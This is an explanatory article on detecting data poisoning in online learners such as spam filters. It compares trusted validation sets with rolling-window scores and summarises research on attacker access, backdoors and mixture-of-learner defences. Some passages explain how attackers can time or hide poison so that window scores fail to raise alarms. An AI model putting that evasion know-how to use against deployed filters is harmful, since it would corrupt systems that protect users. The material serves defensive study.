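# Clean validation data versus rolling-window validation for detecting poisoning in online learning

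## Why does a model that learns from a stream need a validation set?

Online learning trains a model on a stream of examples that arrive over time. The model, called an online learner, updates its parameters with each new example or small batch, and its operator never has a finished dataset. Online learning suits problems that change faster than engineers could rebuild a model from scratch, such as spam filtering, malware detection and predicting which advertisements people will click. However, anyone who can put examples into the stream has some influence over what the model learns. Poisoning is the placing of crafted examples in training data to change what a model learns. To notice the damage, the operator must score the model on some data, and the choice of data determines which kinds of damage will show. The operator can use a trusted set kept apart from the stream or a moving window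 of the stream's latest samples.

Gmail's spam filter, for example, has trained partly on reports from users, who press "Report Spam" to flag a message and "Not Spam" to rescue one from the spam folder. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) describes how Google's anti-abuse system learned from these reports. It explains that a phishing campaign against one bank's customers can change its source and content hourly, so the system has to learn online and from few samples. But *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead the Gmail filter, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

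### How one report changes the filter

The basic algorithm is online gradient descent. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, write its update as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇ℓ(θ(t), x(t), y(t))

Here θ(t) denotes the model's parameters at step t, which in a simple spam filter are one weight for each word. The message that arrives at step t is x(t), recorded as the set of words it contains, and y(t) is its label, 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's prediction was. Its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters the opposite way. The learning rate η sets how far they move.

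Logistic regression adds up the weights of the words present and converts the total into a probability p that the message is spam. The gradient is (p − y)x. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) uses this formula to describe the online learner behind Google's search advertising. In the spam filter, the update changes the weight of every word in the reported message by η(y − p) and leaves all other weights unchanged.

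Suppose, as an invented example, that a filter gives a message of 20 different words a 10% chance of being spam, and a user reports it as spam. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each of the 20 weights rises by 0.09, and the filter's estimate for the same message rises to 40%. A second identical report raises it to 69%. With η = 0.0001, the first report raises the estimate from 10% to 10.02%, and it takes roughly 1,500 reports to reach 50%. Learning fast helps the provider if the message is the first of a phishing campaign, but does harm if it is an ordinary invoice reported by a rival of the firm that sent it. The filter makes the same update in both cases because the update doesn't depend on whether the report was honest.

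A low learning rate therefore gives some protection, though less than the example suggests. The timing of poison matters as well as its quantity, because each update starts from the parameters left by the last one. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, found that learners whose rate decays rapidly were more susceptible to attack. This is probably because poison can arrive early, while the steps are large, and the steps taken on later honest examples are too small to undo it. In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks one after another. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, poisoned one task and varied how strongly the training method resisted change. Stronger resistance cut the relative accuracy drop on later tasks from 12.6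 to 7.4, but raised the drop on earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1. Only a model that never updates is immune, but it can't adapt to spam that changes by the hour.

### Poisoning and drift

The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning by its aim. Indiscriminate poisoning, which it calls availability poisoning, degrades the model on inputs of every kind. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrates such an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source filter, assuming an organisation retrains it about once a week on everyone's mail. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words. These are correctly labelled as spam in the training data, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With a word list drawn from Usenet discussion groups, adding 101 such messages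 to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Describing the poison as 1% of the training data understates the attacker's effort, because the messages were very long. At 2% of the mail, they contained about six times as many words as all the original messages together. SpamBayes learns by counting words rather than following gradients, but the poison still reaches it through the training data.

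A targeted attack aims to cause errors on particular inputs or classes and leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged. In the attack Nelson and colleagues tested, a contractor wants a competitor's bid to go to the victim's spam folder, so it sends the victim spam containing the competitor's name, products and staff. Guessing 30% of the words in the target message was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of targets.

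A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger. For example, a spammer might send junk containing a made-up reference code and have accomplices mark it "not spam" until the filter associates the code with legitimate mail. The filter then works normally until the spammer sends a real campaign containing the code.

Attacks with these aims affect validation scores differently. According to NIST, the operator can usually detect indiscriminate attacks by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy, while targeted attacks are notoriously hard to defend against. One missing bid will hardly change an average over all mail. Breaking the average down can help a little. McMahan and colleagues computed their scores separately by country, query topic and page layout, because in an aggregate figure, a gain in one group can offset a loss in another. Even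 a fine breakdown won't reveal a backdoor unless some of the validation messages contain the trigger.

Honest streams also drift, meaning that the data or the correct answers change over time. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci, 2022) defines drift as a difference in P(X, Y), the joint probability distribution of inputs X and labels Y, between times t1 and t2. The paper calls drift virtual when the inputs change, as when tax season fills inboxes with messages about refunds. Real drift is a change in P(Y | X), the correct label for a given input. For example, users may start reporting a shop's newsletter that they once welcomed, although its text is much the same. This happens readily at Google, where, as Taylor and colleagues put it, spam means anything the user does not want.

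A model that learns from a stream needs updates because the data drifts, but those updates also expose it to poisoning. NIST gives the example of systems that detect attacks on industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent sensor readings because normal operation shifts. An attacker who imitates the readings of corrupted sensors during retraining can make the detector miss a later, real attack.

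### Why training loss does not show the damage

The operator already has the training loss, but it is nearly useless for detecting poisoning. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes poisoning as a nested optimisation in which the attacker chooses the poisoned examples and the learner then chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss over clean and poisoned examples together. Fitting the poisoned examples therefore lowers the training loss just as fitting the clean ones does.

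Suppose that 100 of the last 1,000 reports are false. One version of the filter has not learned the false labels. It misclassifies 18 of the 900 correctly labeled messages and differs from all 100 false labels, so its training error is 11.8%. Another version has learned the false labels. It misclassifies 45 of the correctly labeled messages and matches every false label, so its training error is 4.5%. The second version makes two and a half times as many mistakes on real mail, but its training error is less than half as large.

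Machine learning practitioners usually hold back part of the data, train the model on the rest, and score it on the held-back part. This catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it does not catch poison when the held-back data comes from the same contaminated source. Pawlak and colleagues split a poisoned task into training and validation portions and found that accuracy looked reasonable on the validation portion but was much lower on clean test data, which a real operator would not have had. The operator therefore has to check where the validation examples came from, as well as whether the model has trained on them.

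### The clean set and the rolling window

Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, name two sources of validation data for a model under attack. The first is a clean set V, which is data kept apart from the stream and trusted to contain no poison. For the spam filter it might be a few hundred messages that the provider's own staff have collected and labelled. The score at step t is the average loss of the current model over that set:

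C(t) = (1/|V|) Σ ℓ(θ(t), x, y), summed over every (x, y) in V

where |V| is the number of examples in V. Bursztein recommends something similar under the name "golden dataset": a curated collection of attacks and normal content that a new classifier must predict accurately before it goes into production.

The second source is a rolling window, the most recent W training samples, with new samples pushing out old ones. Its score is

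R(t) = (1/W) Σ ℓ(θ(s), x(s), y(s)), summed over s from t − W + 1 to t

*Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024), a literature review, gives both this sliding average and an average over the whole stream since its start. The longer average is poorly suited to catching an attack because new mistakes barely change it once the stream is long. After a million messages, 100 new mistakes add 0.01 of a percentage point to the overall error rate, compared with ten points in a window of 1,000.

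In the second formula, θ(s) is the model just before it trains on message s under the update rule above, so each message is used to test the model before it is used for training. The survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023) calls this the test-then-train approach; it is also known as prequential evaluation or progressive validation. Scoring after training would make the model look better than it is, because the update is designed to reduce the loss on that message. For a small step, the reduction is about η times the squared length of the gradient. In the earlier example, the logistic loss on the reported message falls from 2.30 to 0.91 after a single update at the higher learning rate, and barely changes at the lower one. An operator who rescored old messages with the current model would therefore see artificially low losses on messages it had recently trained on, and the effect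 would be largest for the model with the highest learning rate.

Test-then-train also has practical advantages. McMahan and colleagues preferred it to a held-out set because it tests the model on the newest data before training on it, as when the model serves live queries, and because every example can be used for both training and testing. But it only prevents the model from being tested on the exact message it has already seen. If 500 false reports of one kind have already shaped the filter, the filter will predict the next one well, and a low loss on that report is a sign that the attack worked.

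With V fixed, C(t) changes only when the parameters change, whereas R(t) can rise because the model has got worse or because this week's mail is harder to classify. McMahan and colleagues had this problem with advertisements, where the best achievable loss depends on the click rate, which varies by country and over the course of a day. They therefore compared models only on exactly the same data and looked at relative changes against a baseline model. A fixed set, however, only measures performance on mail from the month it was collected. According to the survey of active learning, a fixed test set is reasonable for a stream that does not evolve, and Haug and colleagues advise replacing old instances as the data change.

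A defence can use either score in three ways. It can reject a sample, as in Nelson and colleagues' Reject On Negative Impact method, which keeps a message out of training if adding it makes the filter noticeably worse on validation mail. A rule that accepts or rejects a sample or an update by its score is called a gate. The defence can also shift weight between models, as Collinge and colleagues do with a fast and a slow learner, or roll back to an earlier saved version after a harmful update. Pawlak and colleagues save the model before each task and return to that copy if they detect poison. Their detector measures how far the network's internal activations have moved, but a validation score could trigger the same step.

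An attacker who can only write to the stream cannot alter the clean validation set, but people have to label that set, so it tends to be small, and it becomes outdated. The rolling window takes almost no effort to maintain and keeps up with changes in the mail, but its labels are only as accurate as the recipient reports they come from. Taylor and colleagues warn that, even without an attacker, most copies of a new kind of spam could enter training as legitimate mail if fewer than half of its recipients report it. When there is an attacker, they choose a share q of the examples in the window, called its contamination, so the score meant to reveal their interference is computed partly on examples they selected.

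## How does a validation score protect a learner under attack?

A validation score protects a model only if some part of the system changes when the score changes. In the 2019 defence by Collinge and colleagues, the score controls how much each of two models contributes to a prediction. Both models train on the same stream. The fast learner has a high learning rate to keep up with drift, and the slow learner has a low one to resist short attacks. The fast learner dominates the prediction as long as it does well on the validation data, and the slow learner dominates when the fast learner does badly.

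### Mixing a fast and a slow learner

For an input x, each learner gives a probability to every possible label. The system combines them as

f(x) = λ f₁(x) + (1 − λ) f₂(x), with 0 < λ < 1

where f₁ is the fast learner's output, f₂ is the slow learner's, and λ is the fast learner's share. Gradient descent sets λ as well as the models' own parameters:

λ(t) = λ(t−1) − α ∂L/∂λ

L is the loss of the mixed prediction on the validation data, and α is the step size. With a clean set, neither learner trains on the validation data, which affects only λ.

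The direction of the step is easy to see with the log loss, the usual loss for logistic regression. Let f₁ and f₂ now stand for the probabilities that the two learners give to a validation sample's recorded label. The derivative for that sample is

∂L/∂λ = (f₂ − f₁) / (λf₁ + (1 − λ)f₂)

The derivative of the validation loss with respect to λ, the fast learner's weight, is positive when the slow learner does better, so λ falls. For example, suppose the fast learner gives the correct label of an image a probability of 0.3 and the slow learner gives it 0.8. With λ = 0.92, the mixed probability is 0.34 and the derivative is 1.47. If that were the average over the whole validation set, a step with α = 0.1 would take λ from 0.92 to 0.77. Samples that the mixture gets badly wrong have the most influence because the mixed probability is in the derivative's denominator, which is useful when the labels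 are right but dangerous when an attacker has written them.

Collinge and colleagues suggest writing λ as 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and updating s, which keeps λ between 0 and 1 and smooths its movement. They also restrict λ to the range from δ to 1 − δ, for a small positive δ. Without this restriction, λ could get so close to 1 during a long quiet period that it would barely respond when an attack began, because the gradient for s contains the factor λ(1 − λ). This factor is 0.25 when λ is 0.5, 0.074 at 0.92 and only 0.001 at 0.999. If the loss gradient stays constant and the steps are small, λ needs about 62 times as many updates to reach 0.5 from 0.999 as from 0.92.

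The limits on λ also mean that neither learner drops out completely. In the experiment, λ could range from 0.08 to 0.92, so a poisoned fast learner always kept at least 8% of the weight. At 8%, it can change a decision only if the slow learner's preferred label leads the next most probable one by less than 0.09 in probability.

The scheme comes from signal processing, where engineers use adaptive filters for tasks such as cancelling echoes. In *Mean-Square Performance of a Convex Combination of Two Adaptive Filters*, Arenas-García, Figueiras-Vidal and Sayed (2006) adjust λ using the error on the incoming signal, with no separate validation set, so the rolling window is closer to the original method than the clean set is. They show that the mixture eventually performs about as well as the better of its two filters. But they assume that the signal is a linear function of the input plus independent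 noise, and an attacker who chooses inputs and labels together can violate that assumption.

### The test on handwritten digits

Collinge and colleagues tested the mixture on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They first needed a strong attack. Their attacker picks a false label for an image and then adjusts its pixels to solve

maximise A(θ′), where θ′ = θ − η∇ℓ(θ, x, y)

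A is the loss on the data that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and θ′ is the learner's state after training on the poisoned image x with label y. The attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter A after the update, then changes the pixels in the direction that increases A. Because this calculation covers only one update, it avoids the nested optimisation described earlier, in which the attacker must anticipate the result of a whole training run.

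The attacker doesn't know which honest images will arrive between the poisoned ones, so an image designed by looking one update ahead from one exact state of the model may do little in another. To make the poison more robust, the attacker trains a copy of the model on the whole training set. Before designing each new poisoned image, the attacker updates that copy on a random selection of honest images and the poison made so far, then designs the image against the updated copy. Few real attackers would have access to the defender's training data, but Collinge and colleagues assumed it to represent the worst case.

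The mixture consisted of two logistic regression classifiers with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.0001. They trained on 10,000 samples in batches of 32 before the attack began. Poisoned images then made up 17% of the stream, five or six in an average batch, and were designed to raise the overall error as much as possible. The validation set had 200 clean samples. λ, the weight on the fast classifier, was 0.92 before the attack and gradually fell to 0.08 during it. The combined predictions therefore relied mostly on the slow classifier, and the attack did less damage to them. Once the fast classifier had recovered, λ returned to 0.92.

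Collinge and colleagues proposed the rolling window but tested only the clean set. Their experiment shows that 200 trustworthy samples can move the weight in the right direction, but it provides no evidence about a window that contains 17% poison.

The conditions also suited the clean set. Handwritten digits don't change from month to month, so the 200 samples could not go out of date the way a set of trusted emails would. The attack was designed to damage the classifier's predictions, not to manipulate λ. Collinge and colleagues call their results preliminary.

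The value of λ before the attack also indicates a drawback of the defence. In signal processing, the slow filter usually performs better once conditions settle. Arenas-García, Azpicueta-Ruiz and colleagues (2016), in *Combinations of Adaptive Filters*, simulated filters with step sizes of 0.5 and 0.01. The mixture followed the fast filter down to an error of about −30 decibels, then the slow one to about −50, which is a hundred times lower. On MNIST, however, the fast classifier was better before the attack. The slow classifier's learning rate was a thousand times lower, and it had probably not finished learning the digits. Moving the weight to it therefore replaced a poisoned model with an undertrained one. This is worthwhile in a short, severe attack, but the slow classifier also trains on the poison, so the mixture only delays the damage if the attack continues.

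### Rejecting samples without a validation set

The other defence that Collinge and colleagues tested acts before training. It rejects a sample (x, y) if

f_y(x) < β

where f_y(x) is the probability that the current model gives to the label y that arrived with the sample. A rejected sample leaves the parameters unchanged. The idea draws on Nelson and colleagues' Reject On Negative Impact, but this rule needs only one prediction for each sample and no validation data. The current model takes the place of the trusted reference.

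In the experiment β was 0.1, the probability of guessing any one of the ten digits at random, so the rule rejected any label that the model considered less likely than chance. Poison made up 10% of the stream and was designed to make the classifier confuse 6 and 9. Without a defence, the error between those two digits rose from 12% to 25%, while the overall error rose by less. With the rejection rule, the attack had no effect, and the rule did not reduce accuracy when there was no attacker.

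An average score would have made this attack much harder to catch. The ten digits are about equally common, so if those percentages refer to images of 6 and 9, the attack added less than three percentage points to the overall error, or about five extra mistakes on a validation set of 200 images. Collinge and colleagues therefore recommend a separate rejection mechanism for each class.

However, the rule filters new data using the model's current predictions. Consider a spam filter that gives an ordinary invoice a 4% chance of being spam. If a rival reports the invoice as spam, the rule with β = 0.1 correctly discards the report. But if the filter also gives the first message of a new phishing campaign a 4% chance, the rule discards an honest report of that message too. A higher β blocks more poison but also more of the examples that would help the model learn about drift. Collinge and colleagues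 note this trade-off and assume that the model is already fairly stable.

The rule also does little to limit how much an accepted sample changes the model. In logistic regression, the size of the update is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the label, so a sample that just passes at 0.1 has 90% of the largest possible effect. An attacker who knows β can design images that pass narrowly, and each accepted image may make the next more likely to pass. Collinge and colleagues expect their rule to push attackers towards subtler and more persistent poisoning, which their experiment did not include.

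### How poison in the window changes the choice

Suppose an operator uses the mixture with a rolling window instead of the clean set. This would be a natural choice because the operator probably has the scores already, since Haug and colleagues describe test-then-train as the most common way to evaluate models on streams in practice. A simplified calculation illustrates how much poison the window can hold before it misleads the defence.

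Assume that the operator simply uses whichever learner has the lower average loss on the window. The attack has already damaged the fast learner, so its loss on honest samples is higher than the slow learner's by a. But it has learned the poison, so its loss on poisoned samples is lower by b. If a share q of the window is poison, the slow learner's advantage in average loss is

D(q) = (1 − q)a − qb

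The slow learner wins while D(q) is positive. Setting D(q) to zero gives the contamination at which the choice changes:

q* = a / (a + b)

If a = 0.3 and b = 1.2, the threshold is 20%. On a clean set, the slow learner's advantage is 0.30. With 17% poison in the window, the honest samples add 0.83 × 0.3 = 0.249 to its advantage and the poisoned ones subtract 0.17 × 1.2 = 0.204, leaving 0.045. The operator still makes the right choice, but ordinary variation between samples could erase that margin. At 25% poison, the advantage is −0.075, and the operator chooses the poisoned learner.

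The share of poison and the ratio of b to a both matter. With the log loss, b can become very large. If the slow learner gives a poisoned label a probability of 1% and the fast learner gives it 60%, b is 4.1, and the threshold for a = 0.3 falls to 7%. If the score is an error rate, b cannot exceed 1, because one sample can count for at most one mistake, but a is often small. In the earlier example of 1,000 spam reports, the two filters' error rates differed by three percentage points on correctly labelled messages and by 100 points on falsely labelled ones. This gives a = 0.03 and b = 1, so the threshold is 2.9%, well below the 10% of reports that were false.

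Collinge and colleagues' actual rule adjusts λ continuously, so it responds to poison well before the threshold. Suppose, for example, that the slow learner assigns a probability of 0.80 to the correct label of every honest sample, and the fast learner assigns 0.59. For every poisoned sample, the slow learner assigns 0.18 to the attacker's label, and the fast learner assigns 0.60. These probabilities produce the same a and b as before. The table shows the λ between 0.08 and 0.92 that minimises the loss on the window.

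| Poison in the window | Slow learner's advantage in average loss | Learner with the lower average loss | Best λ on the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 | Slow | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.150 | Slow | 0.08 |
| 17% | 0.045 | Slow | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0 | Tie | 0.43 |
| 25% | −0.075 | Fast | 0.64 |
| 35% | −0.225 | Fast | 0.92 |

Up to about 12% poison, λ falls as far as it would with a clean set. Above that it starts to rise, because at λ = 0.08 each poisoned sample pushes it up about seven times as hard as an honest one pushes it down. At 17%, the share of poison in the MNIST experiment, the poisoned learner would keep 30% of the weight, compared with 8% with a clean set. The loss on honest samples would be 0.30 instead of 0.24, still much lower than the 0.52 of the fast learner alone. In this example, moderate contamination therefore weakens the defence gradually, and λ reaches its upper limit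 at about 32% poison.

Rolling-window validation becomes less reliable if the operator scores old stream samples with the learners' current parameters, which the formula for λ uses. Both learners have already trained on those samples, so their measured losses would be too low, especially the fast learner's. If this lowers the fast learner's loss by c relative to the slow learner's, the threshold falls to (a − c)/(a + b). With c = 0.1, it drops from 20% to 13%, and the operator would choose the wrong learner at 17% poison. Test-then-train scoring avoids this if the operator stores both learners' predictions as each sample arrives and computes the gradient for λ from those.

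Validation data can still be useful when some of its labels are wrong. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove that a noisy validation set can be reliable if the chance of a wrong label depends only on the sample's true class and the true label remains more likely than any particular wrong one. Under these conditions, if some available classifier is perfect on clean data, it also has the highest expected accuracy on the noisy data. They calculate that, with 99% probability, accuracy measured on 1,000 noisy samples will overstate accuracy on the noisy distribution by no more than 4.8 percentage points.

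With two classes and equal noise in each, the reason takes one line. If a share ε of labels is flipped at random, a model with true accuracy A will score

(1 − ε)A + ε(1 − A) = ε + (1 − 2ε)A

With 25% of the labels flipped, models that are really 90% and 80% accurate will score 70% and 65%. The gap halves, but the better model still scores higher. No model can gain by predicting the flips because nothing in the input shows which labels are wrong. Crafted poison can have recognisable features, such as an unusual word or a pattern of pixels, that let a model match the attacker's labels while staying mostly right on honest samples. In the threshold, b can then be large while a stays small. Careless users who sometimes press the wrong button are therefore much less of a threat to a rolling window than an attacker who mislabels the same number of messages.

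### Experiments that come close to a comparison

No later experiment appears to have compared a clean validation set with a rolling window under the same attack on an online learner. The closest published work leaves out either the contaminated validation data or the stream. Repeating the MNIST test with a window would be simple, and it would replace the invented values of a and b with measured ones.

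Two members of the original team later studied models trained on a fixed dataset. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues used trusted data to set the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small and makes it less sensitive to individual samples. As with λ, the validation loss controls how strongly the system responds to its training data. They trained classifiers on 5,000 images, up to 35% of them poison, and held back 500 or 1,000 trusted images for validation. For logistic regression, the attacks were very effective when the penalty stayed at the value that worked best on clean data. When they used the trusted images to set the penalty, it grew with the amount of poison before levelling off, and the error rose only moderately.

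This test was harder than the one on the mixture because the attacker knew the trusted images and how the defender used them. Like that test, it used only clean validation data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly splits one dataset into training and validation parts, would put poison in both parts. They did not measure how much worse the result would be.

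Federated learning allows a comparison between two sources of validation data. Many devices, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) adds a check after each round. Ten randomly chosen clients compare the change in the new model's errors in each class with the changes between recently accepted models. If enough of them consider the new model suspicious, the server discards it and returns to the previous one. In the main test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the backdoor made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds.

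Andreina and colleagues compared checks by the server alone, by clients alone and by both. With a history of about 20 accepted models and a threshold of five votes, all three versions caught every attack in this test. The server alone wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of honest updates, depending on how the data was divided, while the clients alone rejected 2% to 3%. When the attacker adapted the backdoor to pass the same check on the attacker's own data, the server alone missed a third of the attacks under two of the three divisions of the data, while the server and clients together missed none.

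None of the validating clients held any backdoor data, so the clients' data and the server's data were both effectively clean. Comparing them therefore doesn't test a clean set against a rolling window. The clients' advantage probably came from having ten separate validators with varied data that the attacker could not see. The experiment supports using several sources of validation data, but it doesn't show what happens if one of them is poisoned.

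Pawlak and colleagues did put poison in the validation data. In the experiment described earlier, the validation data came from the poisoned task itself, so the validation score hid a drop in accuracy on clean test images. When the task was clean, the two scores were nearly equal. In one set of experiments, blurring every training image in the task lowered accuracy on its clean test images by 14.5 percentage points, from about 79%. Dividing five kinds of corruption among the classes lowered it by 41.8 points.

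This is an extreme case because every image is corrupted. With q at 100%, the validation score measures only how well the model has learned the poison. The validation portion was also a fixed part of one task, so the experiment did not test a moving window in which honest samples still outnumber the attacker's.

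## What does each choice assume about the attacker's access to the stream?

A clean set reveals damage only if the attacker can't write to it, and a rolling window does so only if honest samples keep a large enough majority in it. Whether these conditions hold depends on whether the attacker can add samples or change existing ones, write labels or only inputs, see the model and its data, and choose when the poison arrives. Researchers have made very different assumptions about the attacker's access, so a defence that works against one paper's attacker may fail against another's.

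### Samples and labels

A spammer can usually only add to the stream, by sending messages and reporting them. Wang and colleagues model such an attacker, who inserts up to K examples at any position. The attacker in Wang and Chaudhuri instead alters up to K existing examples. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) places the attacker between the data source and the learner, where they can replace each sample as it arrives. Each replacement carries a penalty that can grow with the size of the change.

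An attacker can lower a window's error rate more by altering samples than by adding them. Suppose a damaged filter misclassifies 50 of the 1,000 honest messages in a window, an error rate of 5%. If an attacker adds 50 messages whose labels match the filter's predictions, they push out the 50 oldest messages, which contain two or three of the errors on average, so the rate falls only to about 4.75%. An attacker who knows the model and can replace samples could replace the 50 misclassified messages and reduce the error rate to zero.

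An attacker can also alter a clean set if the operator stores it carelessly. ServiceNow's blog post *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* gives the example of CLIP, an image model trained on data from the web. An attacker can buy some of the domains that supplied the data and put bad content on them. A clean set has the same weakness if the operator stores it as a list of web addresses and downloads the content again before each test. Keeping a copy of the content removes this weakness.

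Some attackers control only the labels. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers such an attacker, for example a loan applicant who poisons the data so that the model will approve their loan. Someone who presses "Not Spam" on another person's message has similar access. The operator could expose a label-only attacker by asking staff to relabel a random part of the window. Relabeling would not expose the attacker Pawlak and colleagues describe, who blurs training images but keeps their correct labels.

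Wang and colleagues also analyse an attacker who supplies inputs for an honest annotator to label. They prove that in some cases no amount of poison can produce the model this attacker wants. For example, suppose the correct labels, +1 and −1, follow a linear rule with weights θ°. Every honestly labelled example satisfies y(θ° · x) > 0. Each update in logistic regression adds a positive multiple of yx to the parameters. The model's component in the direction of θ° can therefore only grow, so the attacker can't turn the classifier into its opposite.

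A window can be unrepresentative even when its labels are correct. Suppose the filter's error rate on real mail rises from 2% to 10%, and the attacker fills half the window with messages that the filter classifies correctly. The window's error rate rises only to 5%. If the operator compares two learners that both classify the attacker's messages correctly, the better learner still has the lower error rate, but the gap between them halves.

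### Semi-online and fully-online attackers

Wang and Chaudhuri define two attackers with the same access and different goals. Both know the whole stream in advance, including the order of the examples, and both can alter up to K of them. The semi-online attacker tries to maximise

A(θ(T))

where T is the length of the stream and A measures the damage the attacker wants. Only the final model matters, as when an operator trains a classifier online and then releases it. The fully-online attacker tries to maximise

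Σ A(θ(t)), summed over t from 1 to T

This goal suits a system that makes predictions while it learns, such as a tool that forecasts share prices.

The attacker's goal affects where the poison goes. When the learning rate was constant or decayed slowly, the attacks on the final model mostly altered examples near the end of the stream. This is the worst place for a rolling window, because the operator would use the last W samples to decide whether to release the model. The fully-online attacks concentrated their changes at the start of the stream or spread them more widely. When the learning rate decayed rapidly, both kinds of attack concentrated on the start. A window might work well then, because the poison leaves it after W more samples, and later honest samples can reveal the damage that remains in the model.

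Wang and colleagues show that a semi-online attacker may need few poisoned examples. If the learner's only defence is a limit on the length of the input vector, the number of poisoned examples needed to get within a distance d of a target model grows with log(1/d), so each halving of the distance takes about the same number of extra examples. In their semi-online experiments, the attacker appended 80 to 200 poisoned examples to the end of the stream. A 200-sample window at the end of training would have been 40% to 100% poison.

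The damage a fully-online attacker can do also depends on the difficulty of the learning task, so an operator can't infer it from the attacker's share of the stream alone. Wang and colleagues compare two artificial problems in which the attacker can insert one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. In the first, the input is either 1 or −1, and the label is its sign. Each clean example contains everything the model needs, and the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. In the second, the input has 10,000 dimensions, and each clean example is informative about only one of them. There the attacker can, with probability above 99%, cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

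### What the attacker knows

Few real attackers could know the whole stream in advance. Wang and Chaudhuri defend assuming this knowledge by arguing that a defender shouldn't rely on secrecy, and that attackers can often work out a model's parameters. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which develops guarantees against poisoning, also assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture, starting parameters, data and settings, because a worst-case guarantee has to cover the best-informed attacker.

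Zhang and colleagues study an attacker who knows the learner's update rule and starting model and sees each sample as it arrives, but doesn't know the later samples or the distribution that produces them. They call an attacker who does know future samples "clairvoyant". The attacker they study estimates the distribution from past samples, uses it to simulate future ones, and plans a series of changes. The attacker makes only the first change, then updates the estimate and plans again. This technique is called model predictive control.

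Zhang and colleagues bound the price of not knowing the distribution. Let d be the total difference between the true distribution and the estimate, c the largest possible cost to the attacker at one step, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The attacker's total cost then exceeds the best achievable cost by at most

γcd / (1 − γ)²

When the honest data comes from a finite collection, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples observed, so quadrupling the samples halves it. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, it allows an excess of 90cd, but the total cost can't exceed 10c, so the bound is informative only when d is below about 0.11. In experiments, however, the attacks came close to the best possible.

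Hiding future data therefore offers the operator little protection if the attacker can watch the stream for long enough. Drift may offer more, because an attacker's estimate of a changing distribution would go out of date, just as a clean validation set does. Zhang and colleagues assume that the honest distribution never changes.

An attacker who can see the stream also knows what is in the rolling window. They could calculate its score and hold back poison whenever the score came close to raising an alarm. The operator can keep a clean set secret, but this protects it only partially, because an attacker with a similar sample can roughly predict how the set's score will move. Wang and Chaudhuri, for example, gave their attacker 200 separate examples to estimate the damage. The attacker can also guess what the clean set lacks. A kind of message that makes up one in 1,000 messages has an 82%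 chance of being absent from a random set of 200, so a targeted attack on such messages would probably not show in the score.

Tampering with the clean set is more serious than reading it, because it leaves the operator without a trusted reference. Wang and colleagues first analyse filters fitted on clean data that the attacker knows but can't change. They then note that such data is rarely completely clean in practice, and design attacks that plant poison in it.

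The table sets out what each kind of validation data needs in order to withstand each kind of access.

| What the attacker can do | What the clean set requires | What the rolling window requires |
|---|---|---|
| Add samples to the stream | The operator collects the set by a route the attacker can't use | Poison stays below the share at which the damaged model scores better |
| Alter stored samples | Only trusted staff can change the stored copy | Nobody can change the stored samples or the predictions recorded when they arrived |
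| Write labels | Trusted people label every sample | False labels are too few, or too random, to favour the damaged model |
| Choose inputs that others label | The set contains the kinds of input under attack | The attacker's inputs don't crowd out those the model gets wrong |
| Choose when to send poison | The operator scores the model often enough to catch a short attack | The attacker can't put too much poison into any W consecutive samples |
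| Read the validation data | The set has no gaps that the attacker can exploit | The defence still works when the attacker can calculate the score |

### How a small share of the stream can fill a window

An operator may know roughly what share ν of the stream an attacker could supply, for example from the number of accounts they could open. The window's score depends on its contamination q, which can be much higher. In a stream of N samples the attacker supplies νN, and if they send them all together, contamination can reach

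q = νN/W, or 100% if νN is larger than W

Suppose the attacker supplies 2,000 of 100,000 samples, so ν is 2%, and the window holds 1,000. If the attacker spreads the poisoned samples evenly, the window contains 20 of them. If the attacker sends them all in a row, the window contains only poisoned samples for a while. The table shows some of the possibilities, counting only window positions wholly inside the attack.

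| How the attacker sends 2,000 samples | Length of the attack | Poison in the window | Window positions at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample in 50 | 100,000 | 20 (2%) | 99,001 |
| One sample in five | 10,000 | 200 (20%) | 9,001 |
| Every second sample | 4,000 | 500 (50%) | 3,001 |
| All in a row | 2,000 | 1,000 (100%) | 1,001 |

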